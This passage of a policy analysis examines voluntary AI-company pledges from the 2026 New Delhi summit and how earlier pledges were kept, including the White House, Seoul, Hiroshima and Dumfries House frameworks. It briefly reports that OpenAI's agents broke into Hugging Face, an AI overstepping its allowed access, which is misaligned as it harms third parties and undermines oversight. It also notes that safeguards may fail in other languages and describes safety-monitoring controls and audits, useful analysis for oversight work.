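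The table covers the eleven signatories named earlier. Singh and colleagues count thirteen but name only five, so the table may be missing two.

| Signatory | Before the pledge | Since 19 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | training text for ten Indian languages, new tests announced with Karya | tests under way, results apparently unpublished |
| Microsoft | Pariksha and Samiksha, both with Karya | survey of 51 benchmarks, with a dashboard |
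| OpenAI | IndQA | unclear |
| Cohere | Aya models, with results in up to 70 languages | unclear |
| Sarvam AI | Indian-language versions of four English tests | unclear |
| Soket | Abhishek Upperwal co-wrote a 2025 paper on a testing framework for neglected languages | unclear |
| Google | partnership with Karya | unclear |
| Meta, Amazon, BharatGen, Gnani.ai | unclear | unclear |

"Unclear" does not mean that a company has done nothing, since the pledge does not require signatories to publish their test results.

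### Who should run the tests

Bhatia and her three co-authors, who work at civil-society groups and universities in the United States, Europe and India, consider the pledge a major step forward but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent testers, including human rights groups, academics and government safety institutes, to test models in many languages. They argue that companies often discourage such testing and should promise not to take legal action against researchers acting in good faith. Some companies already give outsiders special access, but they choose who gets it.

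Bhatia and colleagues accept that companies will keep running their own tests too. They want companies to publish the detailed results regularly and tell the communities that helped build a test what has changed as a result. For example, a Kannada speaker who spends a week writing questions about tuberculosis would find out whether the model's answers improved.

PTI reported that the companies have kept the freedom to choose their tools, benchmarks and systems, and recent experience with language tests gives them a good argument for it. If the pledge had required MMMLU, they would now be reporting high scores on a test that barely distinguishes between leading models. Requiring PAWS-X would have rewarded memorisation. Even IndQA would make a poor compulsory test, because OpenAI kept questions that its own models had failed, which it acknowledges may have put those models at a disadvantage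 against competitors' models. Uppadhyay and colleagues, who criticise current practice, also accept that meaningful tests will have to vary from place to place.

But this freedom makes results hard to compare. In farming, according to IFPRI's *Beyond the model*, most projects test AI for one particular use with their own data and criteria, which makes comparisons between regions difficult. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports fragmented efforts across multilingual benchmarking as a whole. Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation* quotes a team from Google and Cohere, two of the signatories, as also finding that multilingual testing still lacks rigour and consistent adoption.

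Bhatia and colleagues have the better case on publication, because companies could publish their scores, the model version and the number of questions while still choosing their own tests. They would mainly lose the ability to withhold bad results.

Anthropic plans to release its tests, which would let others use them and check them for mistakes. But once the questions are online, future models may learn the answers. A reasonable compromise is to publish some of the questions as examples and keep the rest private. Outsiders would then have to trust whoever holds the private questions, which is a good reason to give them to someone other than the company whose model is being tested.

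Language quality is easier to test independently than many safety questions. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot about tuberculosis in Malayalam, and a nurse in Kochi may judge the reply better than an engineer in San Francisco. Paying for enough questions and raters is harder. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* warns that countries in the Global South may lack the means to evaluate AI systems as they start to use them widely.

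India has more of this capacity than most countries, but much of it has close ties to the signatories. Karya names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research among its partners, and Microsoft's researchers helped build Samiksha. Karya and the Microsoft researchers are unusually open about the faults in their work, so these ties are no reason to dismiss it. But the ties mean that a government or foundation wanting fully independent tests in Indian languages would probably have to pay for them itself.

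## Who checks, and how earlier pledges were kept

Neither Vaishnaw's speech nor PTI's account of the text names anyone to judge whether a signatory has kept its word. Anyone who wants to know must piece the answer together from company websites, an OECD questionnaire, non-profit trackers, academic scorecards and press reports. Most of these began for other purposes.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

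The Asia Group doesn't give a source for its statement that companies are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, or say who expects this. The statement may paraphrase part of the official document that PTI left out, or it may be the consultancy's own forecast. Either way, "such as" allows other channels, so a company could leave the pledges out of a Hiroshima report without breaking its commitment.

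The framework goes back to 2023, when the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies then chaired by Japan, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire in which developers describe how they follow the code. Nineteen organisations had answered when the OECD published *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025), including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Organisations that don't build frontier models can also take part, and a Korean preparatory school was among those that answered.

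The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. They cover how a company finds and manages risks, secures its systems, documents its models, governs itself, labels AI-generated content, funds safety research and contributes to society. None is about usage statistics or testing in different languages. A company could mention its usage figures when answering a question on research into socio-economic risks, and its language tests when answering one on models' capabilities and limitations, but it could just as easily leave both out.

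According to Brookings, the framework's stated purposes include making companies' practices comparable. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) does little to help readers compare them. Most of its answers are a sentence or two referring readers to the company's own website, so people who go to the OECD for an outside view of Anthropic are mostly sent back to Anthropic's own account. For example, the answer on socio-economic risks cites, among other sections, one on economic research in which Anthropic describes its usage reports.

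The OECD released version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, mainly to make reporting easier for small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). The new form distinguishes between companies that build models, companies that build applications, and organisations that only use AI. It relies on tick-box answers, which are easier to compare than essays but give less detail. The *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* also lets companies name the tools and metrics they use. This field is probably the best place to report on the multilingual pledge. Microsoft, for example, could enter Samiksha there. But naming a benchmark doesn't show how a model scored on it. The OECD (2026) lists AI agents and smaller firms among the main changes, but not usage statistics or languages.

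The OECD had published 35 reports in 2026 by 19 November. Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic had each filed one. Google probably had too, since an unnamed American entry matches one from April 2025, when the OECD confirmed that Google had taken part. Amazon's only report dates from October 2025. Meta, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket have never filed. The last four are Indian, but nationality doesn't explain their absence, since Infosys, an Indian IT services company, has filed twice.

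Amazon and Mistral were among more than 50 organisations that had told the OECD they would complete the new version, but neither had filed by 19 November. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so neither has missed a closing date. However, the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a report at least every 12 months, and Amazon has now gone longer than that without filing one.

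Under the same rules, the OECD's staff check only that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied links that work. They don't assess whether the answers are true. If someone else shows that an answer is false, the OECD may impose the mild penalty of removing the organisation from its public list. A company could lose its place this way if it claimed to have tested its chatbot in forty languages but had tested it in only four.

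### A signatory's own account

Anthropic's public page on its voluntary commitments, last updated on 23 July 2026, lists the New Delhi pledges as "related commitments" in two places. One is next to the company's economic research, where it counts six usage reports so far. The other follows a passage about access to its models, in which Anthropic says it tests Claude in many languages, increasingly with questions written by native speakers. It also says it publishes multilingual benchmark results in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models.

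The page usefully shows outsiders where to look, but it has the usual weakness of self-assessment. Anthropic doesn't quote the pledges clause by clause or say whether it considers them met. The passage on languages doesn't give the number of languages or name a local partner, although the company had announced its work with Karya months earlier. To check the multilingual pledge, a reader would have to open the system cards one at a time.

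### The Partnership on AI's trackers

The Partnership on AI has come closest to volunteering to check whether the commitments are kept. A week after the summit, it made the most specific offer of follow-up so far, promising to track progress on past and future summit commitments and to be able to state "exactly where we stand on implementation".

On 6 July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced two projects that could fulfil it. The first is the Global AI Progress Hub, a website where organisations will record their actions, progress and results. The second is an annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, which will assess whether the recorded actions have had any effect. Most of the value is in the report, because organisations report on themselves in the Hub, as they do for the OECD.

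The public will get access to the Hub in spring 2027, at most a few months before the Geneva summit. According to the July announcement, the Hub will begin to track actions that come out of summits, but Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* describes it as starting with the organisation's own partners and adding summit outcomes over time. The Hub may therefore not yet cover the New Delhi pledges when the first one falls due.

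Four of the eleven signatories (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, then called Facebook) founded the organisation in 2016 with IBM. Its partners are helping to pay for the new projects. The working group behind the annual report will include people from outside the partnership, which should help. But a report finding that a founder had broken its promise would be better evidence of independence than any description of the method.

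The Partnership on AI has already done something close to a check of the usage pledge. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes the Partnership's May 2026 review of 13 model developers. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, and one of the four practices they examined was whether developers share information on usage. If they repeated the review in the summer of 2027 and added the Indian signatories, it would be very nearly a compliance report.

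### Geneva as the deadline

The usage pledge falls due at the Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. A company that publishes before 21 June meets the deadline however it is interpreted. The multilingual pledge has no deadline, so a company that has tested nothing by the summit can truthfully say it still intends to.

Nobody is obliged to raise the subject in Geneva. The summits have no permanent secretariat, or standing office, to keep records and follow up on promises. The series began as a single British event, with no treaty to set up such an office and no budget to pay for one, and each host has since chosen its own name, themes and guests. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes the meetings as becoming more regular and notes recommendations to establish them more firmly.

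A secretariat would need money and a mandate from governments that disagree about what the summits are for. The American delegation came to New Delhi to argue against centralised oversight of AI and would be unlikely to support an office that looked like a first step towards it. Host governments also have little to gain, because they get attention for announcing new pledges, and auditing the previous host's would embarrass the companies they have just invited.

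The companies made their promises beside an Indian minister, but Swiss officials will run the meeting where the first promise falls due. Switzerland could still ask each of the eleven signatories for a link to its statistics and a list of the languages it has tested. Outsiders could suggest this on the regular calls that the Partnership on AI planned to hold from spring 2026 to collect recommendations for the Swiss hosts. The Partnership's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) reports a discussion of Switzerland's style of governing as participatory and deliberately unhurried.

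### The White House commitments of 2023

The most detailed evidence of how companies treat such pledges comes from the White House commitments of 2023, which are separate from the White House accord of September 2026. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments, which included attacking their own models to find dangerous flaws, sharing information about risks, marking AI-generated sound and images, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

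The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked this using public documents. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the text's own wording. For instance, a promise to empower safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children became four indicators. They collected what each of the 16 companies had published about itself up to the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports.

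Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if public evidence showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Some of the points were easy to earn. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but those that make no audio or images got full marks automatically. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 84%. Every company had reported what its models can do, which also helps to market the models.

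Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and eleven of them scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because with eleven zeros and no company scoring full marks, the average could not exceed 20.8%.

These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the others in private and still scored zero. Companies have a reasonable excuse for saying little about how they secure model weights, since the details would help thieves. The scores also don't show whether a company did anything because of its pledge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better.

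Companies sometimes judged their own compliance generously. Wang and colleagues found that Meta counted publications about its models as sharing information on risks, although the commitment meant more than publishing. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but didn't make clear that they covered its AI systems. The researchers gave neither company the point for these measures. They praised Anthropic's tracking page as an example for others, but noted that having such a page doesn't prove that a company meets the commitments.

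Journalists can do some of this checking with fewer resources. According to Wang and colleagues, *MIT Technology Review* wrote to the first seven signatories of an earlier pledge a year after they signed to ask what they had done, and six answered. A reporter could send the same letter to the New Delhi signatories in February 2027, four months before their deadline.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

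The Seoul safety commitments are a closer match, because their deadline was also the next summit. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised that by the Paris summit of February 2025 they would publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks from their models.

An outside group, the American watchdog The Midas Project, again did the checking, publishing its Seoul Commitment Tracker after the deadline. According to ITU, the watchdog found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a reprint of the watchdog's press release, adds that six companies received an F and that the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The watchdog therefore considered even the better frameworks rather weak, with vague thresholds for deciding when a risk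 was too great.

Four more companies have joined since Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve had published frameworks by December 2025. Its companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither among the twelve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight of these companies as having failed to honour their commitment.

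Ten of the original sixteen companies had frameworks by then. Ten had also met the commitments at least partly at the deadline, which suggests that few of the companies that missed it caught up later. This is probably partly because there was no penalty, and companies without a framework had already received their bad press by the end of the Paris summit.

Besides publishing a framework, companies promised in the Seoul text not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified levels of danger. This was the judgement of seven outside reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026),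 who called the changes "moving the goalposts". Anthropic again received the index's highest overall grade, a C+.

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers share that concern, so its marking is likely to be strict. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises developers who let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. That objection has some merit for the grades, but it doesn't affect the finding about pauses, which concerns changes to the companies' own published policies.

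### What went with compliance

All seven foreign signatories of the New Delhi commitments also signed the earlier White House and Seoul pledges, so they have a track record on such pledges. The four Indian signatories signed neither.

| Signatory | White House score | Seoul framework published | Latest Hiroshima report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | yes | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | 80% | yes | October 2026 |
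| Google | 77% | yes | October 2026 (probably) |
| Microsoft | 73% | yes | October 2026 |
| Amazon | 67% | yes | October 2025 |
| Meta | 67% | yes | none |
| Cohere | 43% | yes | October 2026 |
| Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Soket | did not sign | did not sign | none |

The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the top six scores in the White House study, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten. Early signatories also scored higher, with an average of 69% for the first group to sign and 45% for the second. These two features overlap almost completely, because six of the seven companies in the first group were Forum members. The seventh, Inflection AI, never joined and scored 37%, much like the later signatories. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early mattered less than whatever the Forum's members have in common.

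The reason may simply be size. The members are large or very well funded, and they employ people to write the documents that researchers look for. If size is the reason, Sarvam AI and Soket are at a disadvantage even if they act in good faith.

Whether a promise is kept seems to depend at least as much on the kind of promise as on the kind of company. Companies did best where the promised action also served them commercially, such as describing what their models can do. They also did fairly well on promises to publish a particular document by a particular date, and all seven foreign signatories eventually produced a Seoul framework. The promise to stop building a model under certain conditions has held up much worse, which is unsurprising, since a company that keeps it could lose its place in the market.

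The usage pledge resembles the earlier pledges that were better kept. It has a date and a visible product, and a report on how millions of people use a company's chatbot is good publicity. Judging by how earlier pledges were kept, all seven foreign signatories will probably publish something before Geneva, although Meta, Amazon and Cohere have less to show so far than the other four. The multilingual pledge has no date and doesn't require companies to publish anything, and poor scores in Tamil would not be good publicity.

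Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as success, fit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify the result. As an example of a better fit, they cite the White House's 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different services. Google and Soket accepted the same text in New Delhi. Wang and colleagues also suggest a report six months after signing on what each company has done, which would have been due in August 2026 for the New Delhi signatories.

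### When a broken promise has legal consequences

A company that publishes nothing by June 2027 will not break a law merely by missing the date. For now, the law matters mostly when a company uses the promise to sell something. Nolan reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers for the safety index, hopes the commitments will start a process that ends in binding international agreements.

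In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It has used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then allowing others to see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order that resulted from the settlement.

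European Union law fits even more closely. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers by failing to follow a code of conduct that it advertises that it follows. The broken commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and it must be likely to affect what consumers buy. The promise to publish usage statistics would probably count as firm and verifiable, while the companies' statement that they "aspire" to better performance across the world would not. But missing statistics seem unlikely to change anyone's decision to pay for a chatbot.

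India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers misleading advertisements, with fines of up to 1 million rupees for a first offence. Suppose a company advertised in Chennai that it had tested its chatbot's medical answers in Tamil under the New Delhi commitments, but had run no such test. Someone with a sick child might choose the chatbot because of that claim, and a regulator would have a reasonable case, which it would not have if the company had said nothing about Tamil.

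Investors can also sue listed companies over false statements that matter to the share price, but American courts often dismiss suits over vague aspirations, which they treat as ordinary corporate optimism. All these rules apply to what companies claim, so cautious lawyers have a reason to say as little about the pledges as possible. Publishing statistics also carries some legal risk, because a company that breached its own privacy policy by doing so could be in more trouble than one that published none.

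### Two invented signatories

Tamarind and Juniper are two invented companies, each with a popular chatbot. Tamarind does the minimum required under PTI's account of the text, while Juniper does the work well.

| Clause | Tamarind | Juniper |
|---|---|---|
| Work to enhance analysis of AI adoption | sends an economist to speak on a panel | publishes its categories and how often its software mislabels a conversation |
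| Publish statistics from usage data | one table of five topics, from one week of one app | figures by country and type of work, with a list of the customers left out |
| Anonymise, aggregate and categorise the data, and respect privacy promises | five worldwide percentages, which identify nobody | minimum group sizes, and an outside team that tries to identify users |
| Publish by the next summit | 20 June 2027 | December 2026, and again in May 2027 |
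| Evaluate systems on a subset of languages and cultural contexts | German and Portuguese, with some questions on local customs, and no published results | 14 languages, including Odia and Hausa, with a score for each |
| Collaborate locally on tests for underrepresented languages | gives a university in Ranchi free access to its model for a test in Kurukh, an Indian language | pays local groups to write questions and tells them what it changed as a result |

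Tamarind meets every clause. The first requires only effort, and a panel counts as effort. For the second, five topics count as a set of categories, and a week of conversations counts as usage data. The percentages are too broad to expose anyone, and the table is published a day early. German and Portuguese are a subset of the world's languages, and Kurukh, which has roughly two million speakers, has few tests. An official in Ranchi would learn nothing from Tamarind's table about how people in Jharkhand use AI, but the commitments don't require the table to show that.

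Juniper passes the same clauses and gets no formal credit for the difference, but other people can use its work. The official could look up India, compare December with May, and see that the chatbot scores 20 points lower in Odia than in English. Unlike Tamarind, Juniper also risks a newspaper headline about the Odia score.

Wang and colleagues' method gives one point for each clause supported by public evidence. An outsider using it would give Juniper six out of six. Tamarind would get three points for its table and one for Kurukh, provided the university mentioned its help. It might get another for the panel, but none for the language tests, because it kept them private.

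A third hypothetical company, Larch, does everything Tamarind does except run the tests in German and Portuguese. Larch gets the same score as Tamarind, even though it has broken the multilingual pledge and Tamarind has kept it. Tamarind could show the difference by publishing the name of the model it tested, the languages and the date, without revealing any results.

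## What the commitments leave out

Critics of the summit objected less to what the companies promised than to what their two pledges omit, namely the dangers of advanced AI, the concentration of computing power, and the small influence of civil society. Some of these complaints apply equally to the governments' Declaration, which the critics did not always distinguish from the commitments.

### Safety

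Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that people at the summit had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control (when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system) "with greater urgency than ever", but only in the corridors. None of it reached what he called the official outcome. Brakel may also have had the Declaration in mind, but his complaint fits the commitments well.

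The usage pledge would do little for any of his three examples. OpenAI's statistics cover only people who give their age as 18 or over, so a 14-year-old who confides in ChatGPT every night is either missing from them or, if she lied about her age, counted as an adult. Requests for help with a biological weapon would be rare, and the published figures leave out groups below a minimum size.

Usage statistics also describe what people ask of an AI system, not what it does unasked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Keeping both New Delhi pledges would not have prevented this. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, says the break-in set off the latest push for safety measures.

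Stuart Russell, who hopes the commitments will lead to binding international agreements, was kinder, telling Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all. That defends the pledges as a first step, and the defense depends on someone taking the next one. By December, Russell sounded less patient. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reports that he told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. Ten months is too short to judge his hope, since treaties take years, but the main companies have so far moved on to further voluntary agreements.

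Defenders can also point out that the New Delhi commitments did not release the seven foreign signatories from the safety promises they made in Seoul. But several of those companies have since loosened their promises, and the four Indian signatories had made none.

Another reply is that exclusion by language is itself a harm. Singh and colleagues come closest to this view, arguing that getting AI to people who lack it is a legitimate aim of international cooperation in its own right and need not wait until governments have dealt with safety. A village health worker who cannot get a usable answer in Santali is worse off today, whatever happens with more advanced systems later.

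This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the commitments cover trivial subjects, but a weak one to Brakel, who did not object to language tests. The two concerns overlap, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English and comply with it in another language. The signatories could have promised to check whether their safeguards work in every language they test. That would have added one sentence to the multilingual pledge and modest costs for companies already planning to test in those languages.

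The summit still did some work on safety. According to Singh and colleagues, the working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of resources for testing and deploying AI in the Global South. The Declaration recognises a "Trusted AI Commons" with a similar purpose, which is probably the same project renamed.

### Computing power and control

Nolan writes that the Declaration called for equitable AI but sidestepped the fact that a handful of economies and corporations hold the computing power, data and expertise to build frontier models. The commitments don't address this either, since a company can keep both pledges without giving anyone else computing power or a say over its models.

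Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the "Global Majority", their term for the Global South, risks "renting Big Tech's models". They work at the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights and press freedom groups, and at a research centre of the National Law University Delhi. A hospital in Mysuru that rents a foreign model may get excellent service for years, but the model's owner sets the price and can end the arrangement.

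The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a similar argument to Nolan about governments. He said relying on a trustworthy partner is fine, but a country that doubts its partner should prepare a "Plan B". He did not want a world with "two hegemons who each control part of the world". Nolan found this worry especially strong in Europe after Donald Trump's efforts to acquire Greenland.

The multilingual pledge could even increase the dependence. If community groups in Karnataka help an American company improve its Kannada, the hospital has less reason to buy an Indian model. But if the groups' tests are public, Sarvam AI can use them too. The effect therefore depends largely on who owns the tests, which is unclear from PTI's account of the pledge.

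Michael Kratsios, the White House official who rejected centralised oversight of AI at the summit, gave the American reply. He argued that a country is truly sovereign when it has the best available technology and puts it to work for its own citizens. He called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country because AI's supply chain is so complex, and proposed that countries build their own capabilities on American technology. He is right about self-sufficiency, but he was also promoting his country's products, and his argument does not address Bengio's concern that a supplier could withdraw access.

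His rejection of global governance better explains why the Declaration was mild than why the commitments were. India wanted the United States to sign the Declaration, and a tougher text might have lost its signature. The companies' pledges didn't need any government's signature. American companies may still have been reluctant to promise more abroad than their own government wanted, though there is no direct evidence of this.

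If the planned investment arrives, it will do far more than either of the New Delhi commitments to change where the world's AI computers are. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, and the Indian conglomerate Adani committed $100 billion to data centres running on renewable energy by 2035. Singh and colleagues add that the Indian government aims to have 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, by the end of 2026.

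The location of the computers does not determine who controls the models, though. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a data centre business owned by the Indian company TCS, but OpenAI, an American company, will still decide what its models do. One essay in Singh and colleagues' collection recommends that India seek leverage instead of self-sufficiency, by making itself hard to replace in parts of the supply chain such as packaging and testing processors.

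The criticism is fairer when aimed at Vaishnaw's description of the pledges as part of a "global south-led perspective on AI governance", since it would be unreasonable to expect a promise about statistics to redistribute chips. The pledges may give countries in the Global South better information, but the companies keep the power to act on much of it.

### Who had a say

Hickok and colleagues also make the most detailed argument about participation. They credit India with doing more than earlier hosts. It set up working and expert groups, put civil society sessions on the main programme, and accredited events that outsiders organised. Their own event drew more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments.

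They object that little of this reached the people making decisions. They write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted", and that the organisers did not let civil society groups in on 19 February, the day of Modi's speech. These groups were therefore also absent when Vaishnaw announced the commitments that day. Hickok and colleagues call the general pattern a "participation paradox", in which civil society gets more invitations to speak but remains largely excluded from setting the agenda.

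They fear that fewer groups from the Global South will take part in Geneva without a dedicated effort to bring them. They also want future hosts to put governments, companies and civil society in the same working sessions, and to explain in advance how written contributions will affect the outcome. Some internet governance meetings, such as the Internet Governance Forum, already work somewhat like this.

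This account comes from representatives of some of the organisations that want more influence, but it is specific enough to take seriously. A company could reply that whoever makes a voluntary promise should decide what it says, and that a charity in Ranchi has no right to draft Google's. That argument is fairly strong for the usage pledge, which companies can carry out alone.

Leaving local groups out of the drafting works badly for the multilingual pledge, which depends on them to help develop tests. If they had helped to write it, they might have asked for fair pay, ownership of their test questions and the right to publish a model's scores. PTI's account mentions none of these terms. The groups can still bargain for them on each project, but a small organisation negotiating alone with Microsoft is in a weak position.

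### India's own rules

India's domestic AI policy helps explain why the pledges carry no penalties. In November 2025 its IT ministry published AI governance guidelines that advised against a general AI law for now. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The reasoning is that existing laws on data, consumer protection and online content already cover many harms, and the government can amend them where they fall short. A broad new law might also burden Indian start-ups more than foreign companies with large legal departments.

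The government is much stricter about particular harms. New rules on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI, came into force on 20 February 2026, the day after Vaishnaw's announcement. Online platforms must label such content and remove unlawful material within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36 hours. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and take steps to check the answer. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

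Google is subject to both approaches. It will face some embarrassment if it publishes no usage statistics by June 2027, but it could be taken to court if YouTube leaves an unlawful deepfake online after an order to remove it.

The deepfake rules partly address Brakel's point about child safety, since they cover fake sexual images of children. But they mostly apply after someone has made and posted the material. They do not cover a chatbot that privately encourages a teenager to harm herself, or an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers. Three hours is also very little time to judge a borderline case, so platforms may remove lawful satire to be safe.

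India's preference for light rules is therefore a reasonable defence of making the commitments voluntary, at least for a country that wants to attract developers. It is a weaker defence of their narrow scope, because a voluntary pledge can cover safety as easily as languages.

### The White House accord

Seven months after New Delhi, several of the same companies signed a voluntary agreement about safety, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The heads of six companies agreed to it on 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump. According to Duball, the six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which some reports list under its parent company, SpaceX).

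It has four parts. Companies are to adopt controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. Staff with real authority are to make sure models don't hack into computer systems. Outside auditors are to assess each company, and an independent committee of its board is to review reports on how well the controls work.

The accord addresses loss of control and the hacking-related part of national security much more directly than the New Delhi text does. The press accounts do not mention usage statistics, languages or child safety.

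Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission. Duball presents the accord as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress remains deadlocked. The accord is consistent with Kratsios's position in New Delhi, since the administration evidently accepts safety promises that companies make in Washington without involving an international body.

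The original text had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce when and how it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene the board committee that reviews compliance |

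LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes these deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan's description of them as voluntary seems more accurate. She also notes that nobody has set a deadline for the auditors' reports, so a company could hire an auditor on 30 December and wait years for the result.

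Auditors have also raised objections. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of oversight of AI auditors a giant loophole. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the profession needs rules, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both work for companies that sell audits and would probably gain from such rules, but they have identified a real weakness, since a company that can choose any auditor may prefer a lenient one.

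The standards matter as much as the auditor. Suppose a company's internal standard lets an AI agent use the internet for up to an hour without supervision. If no agent exceeds the hour, the company passes its audit, even though an hour may be long enough to break into another firm's servers. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors could at least advise on them.

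Reactions to the accord as a whole varied. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions to answer. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

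Despite these faults, the New Delhi commitments could have adopted the idea of an audit. If a company kept its language scores private, an auditor could confirm, without revealing them, that the company had tested its main model in Tamil, for example, with a reasonable number of questions.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent agreement, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, came from Britain. King Charles III met AI leaders in September 2026 at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then developed the principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities, civil society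 and philanthropy.

It is doubtful that anyone signed the principles in the usual sense. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation refers to participants and contributors. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories. This makes it harder to accuse a particular company of breaking its word.

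The ten principles cover more of the missing subjects than the White House accord does, though in much vaguer terms. They include caution "at the frontier". The Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that developers are to address "potential existential risks". Thesis9 describes a passage on protecting children and vulnerable adults from manipulation by AI. According to Faisal, the principles also oppose unchecked power for any person, company or country, and have humans make any decision to kill, convict, or deny someone care or freedom.

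Most of the principles are worded so broadly that few people would disagree with them. "Unchecked power" could describe a company that controls a tenth of the world's AI chips, or only one that answers to no court. The passage on decisions is more useful because violations are easier to recognize. A hospital that let software refuse a patient treatment without involving a doctor would clearly have departed from the principles.

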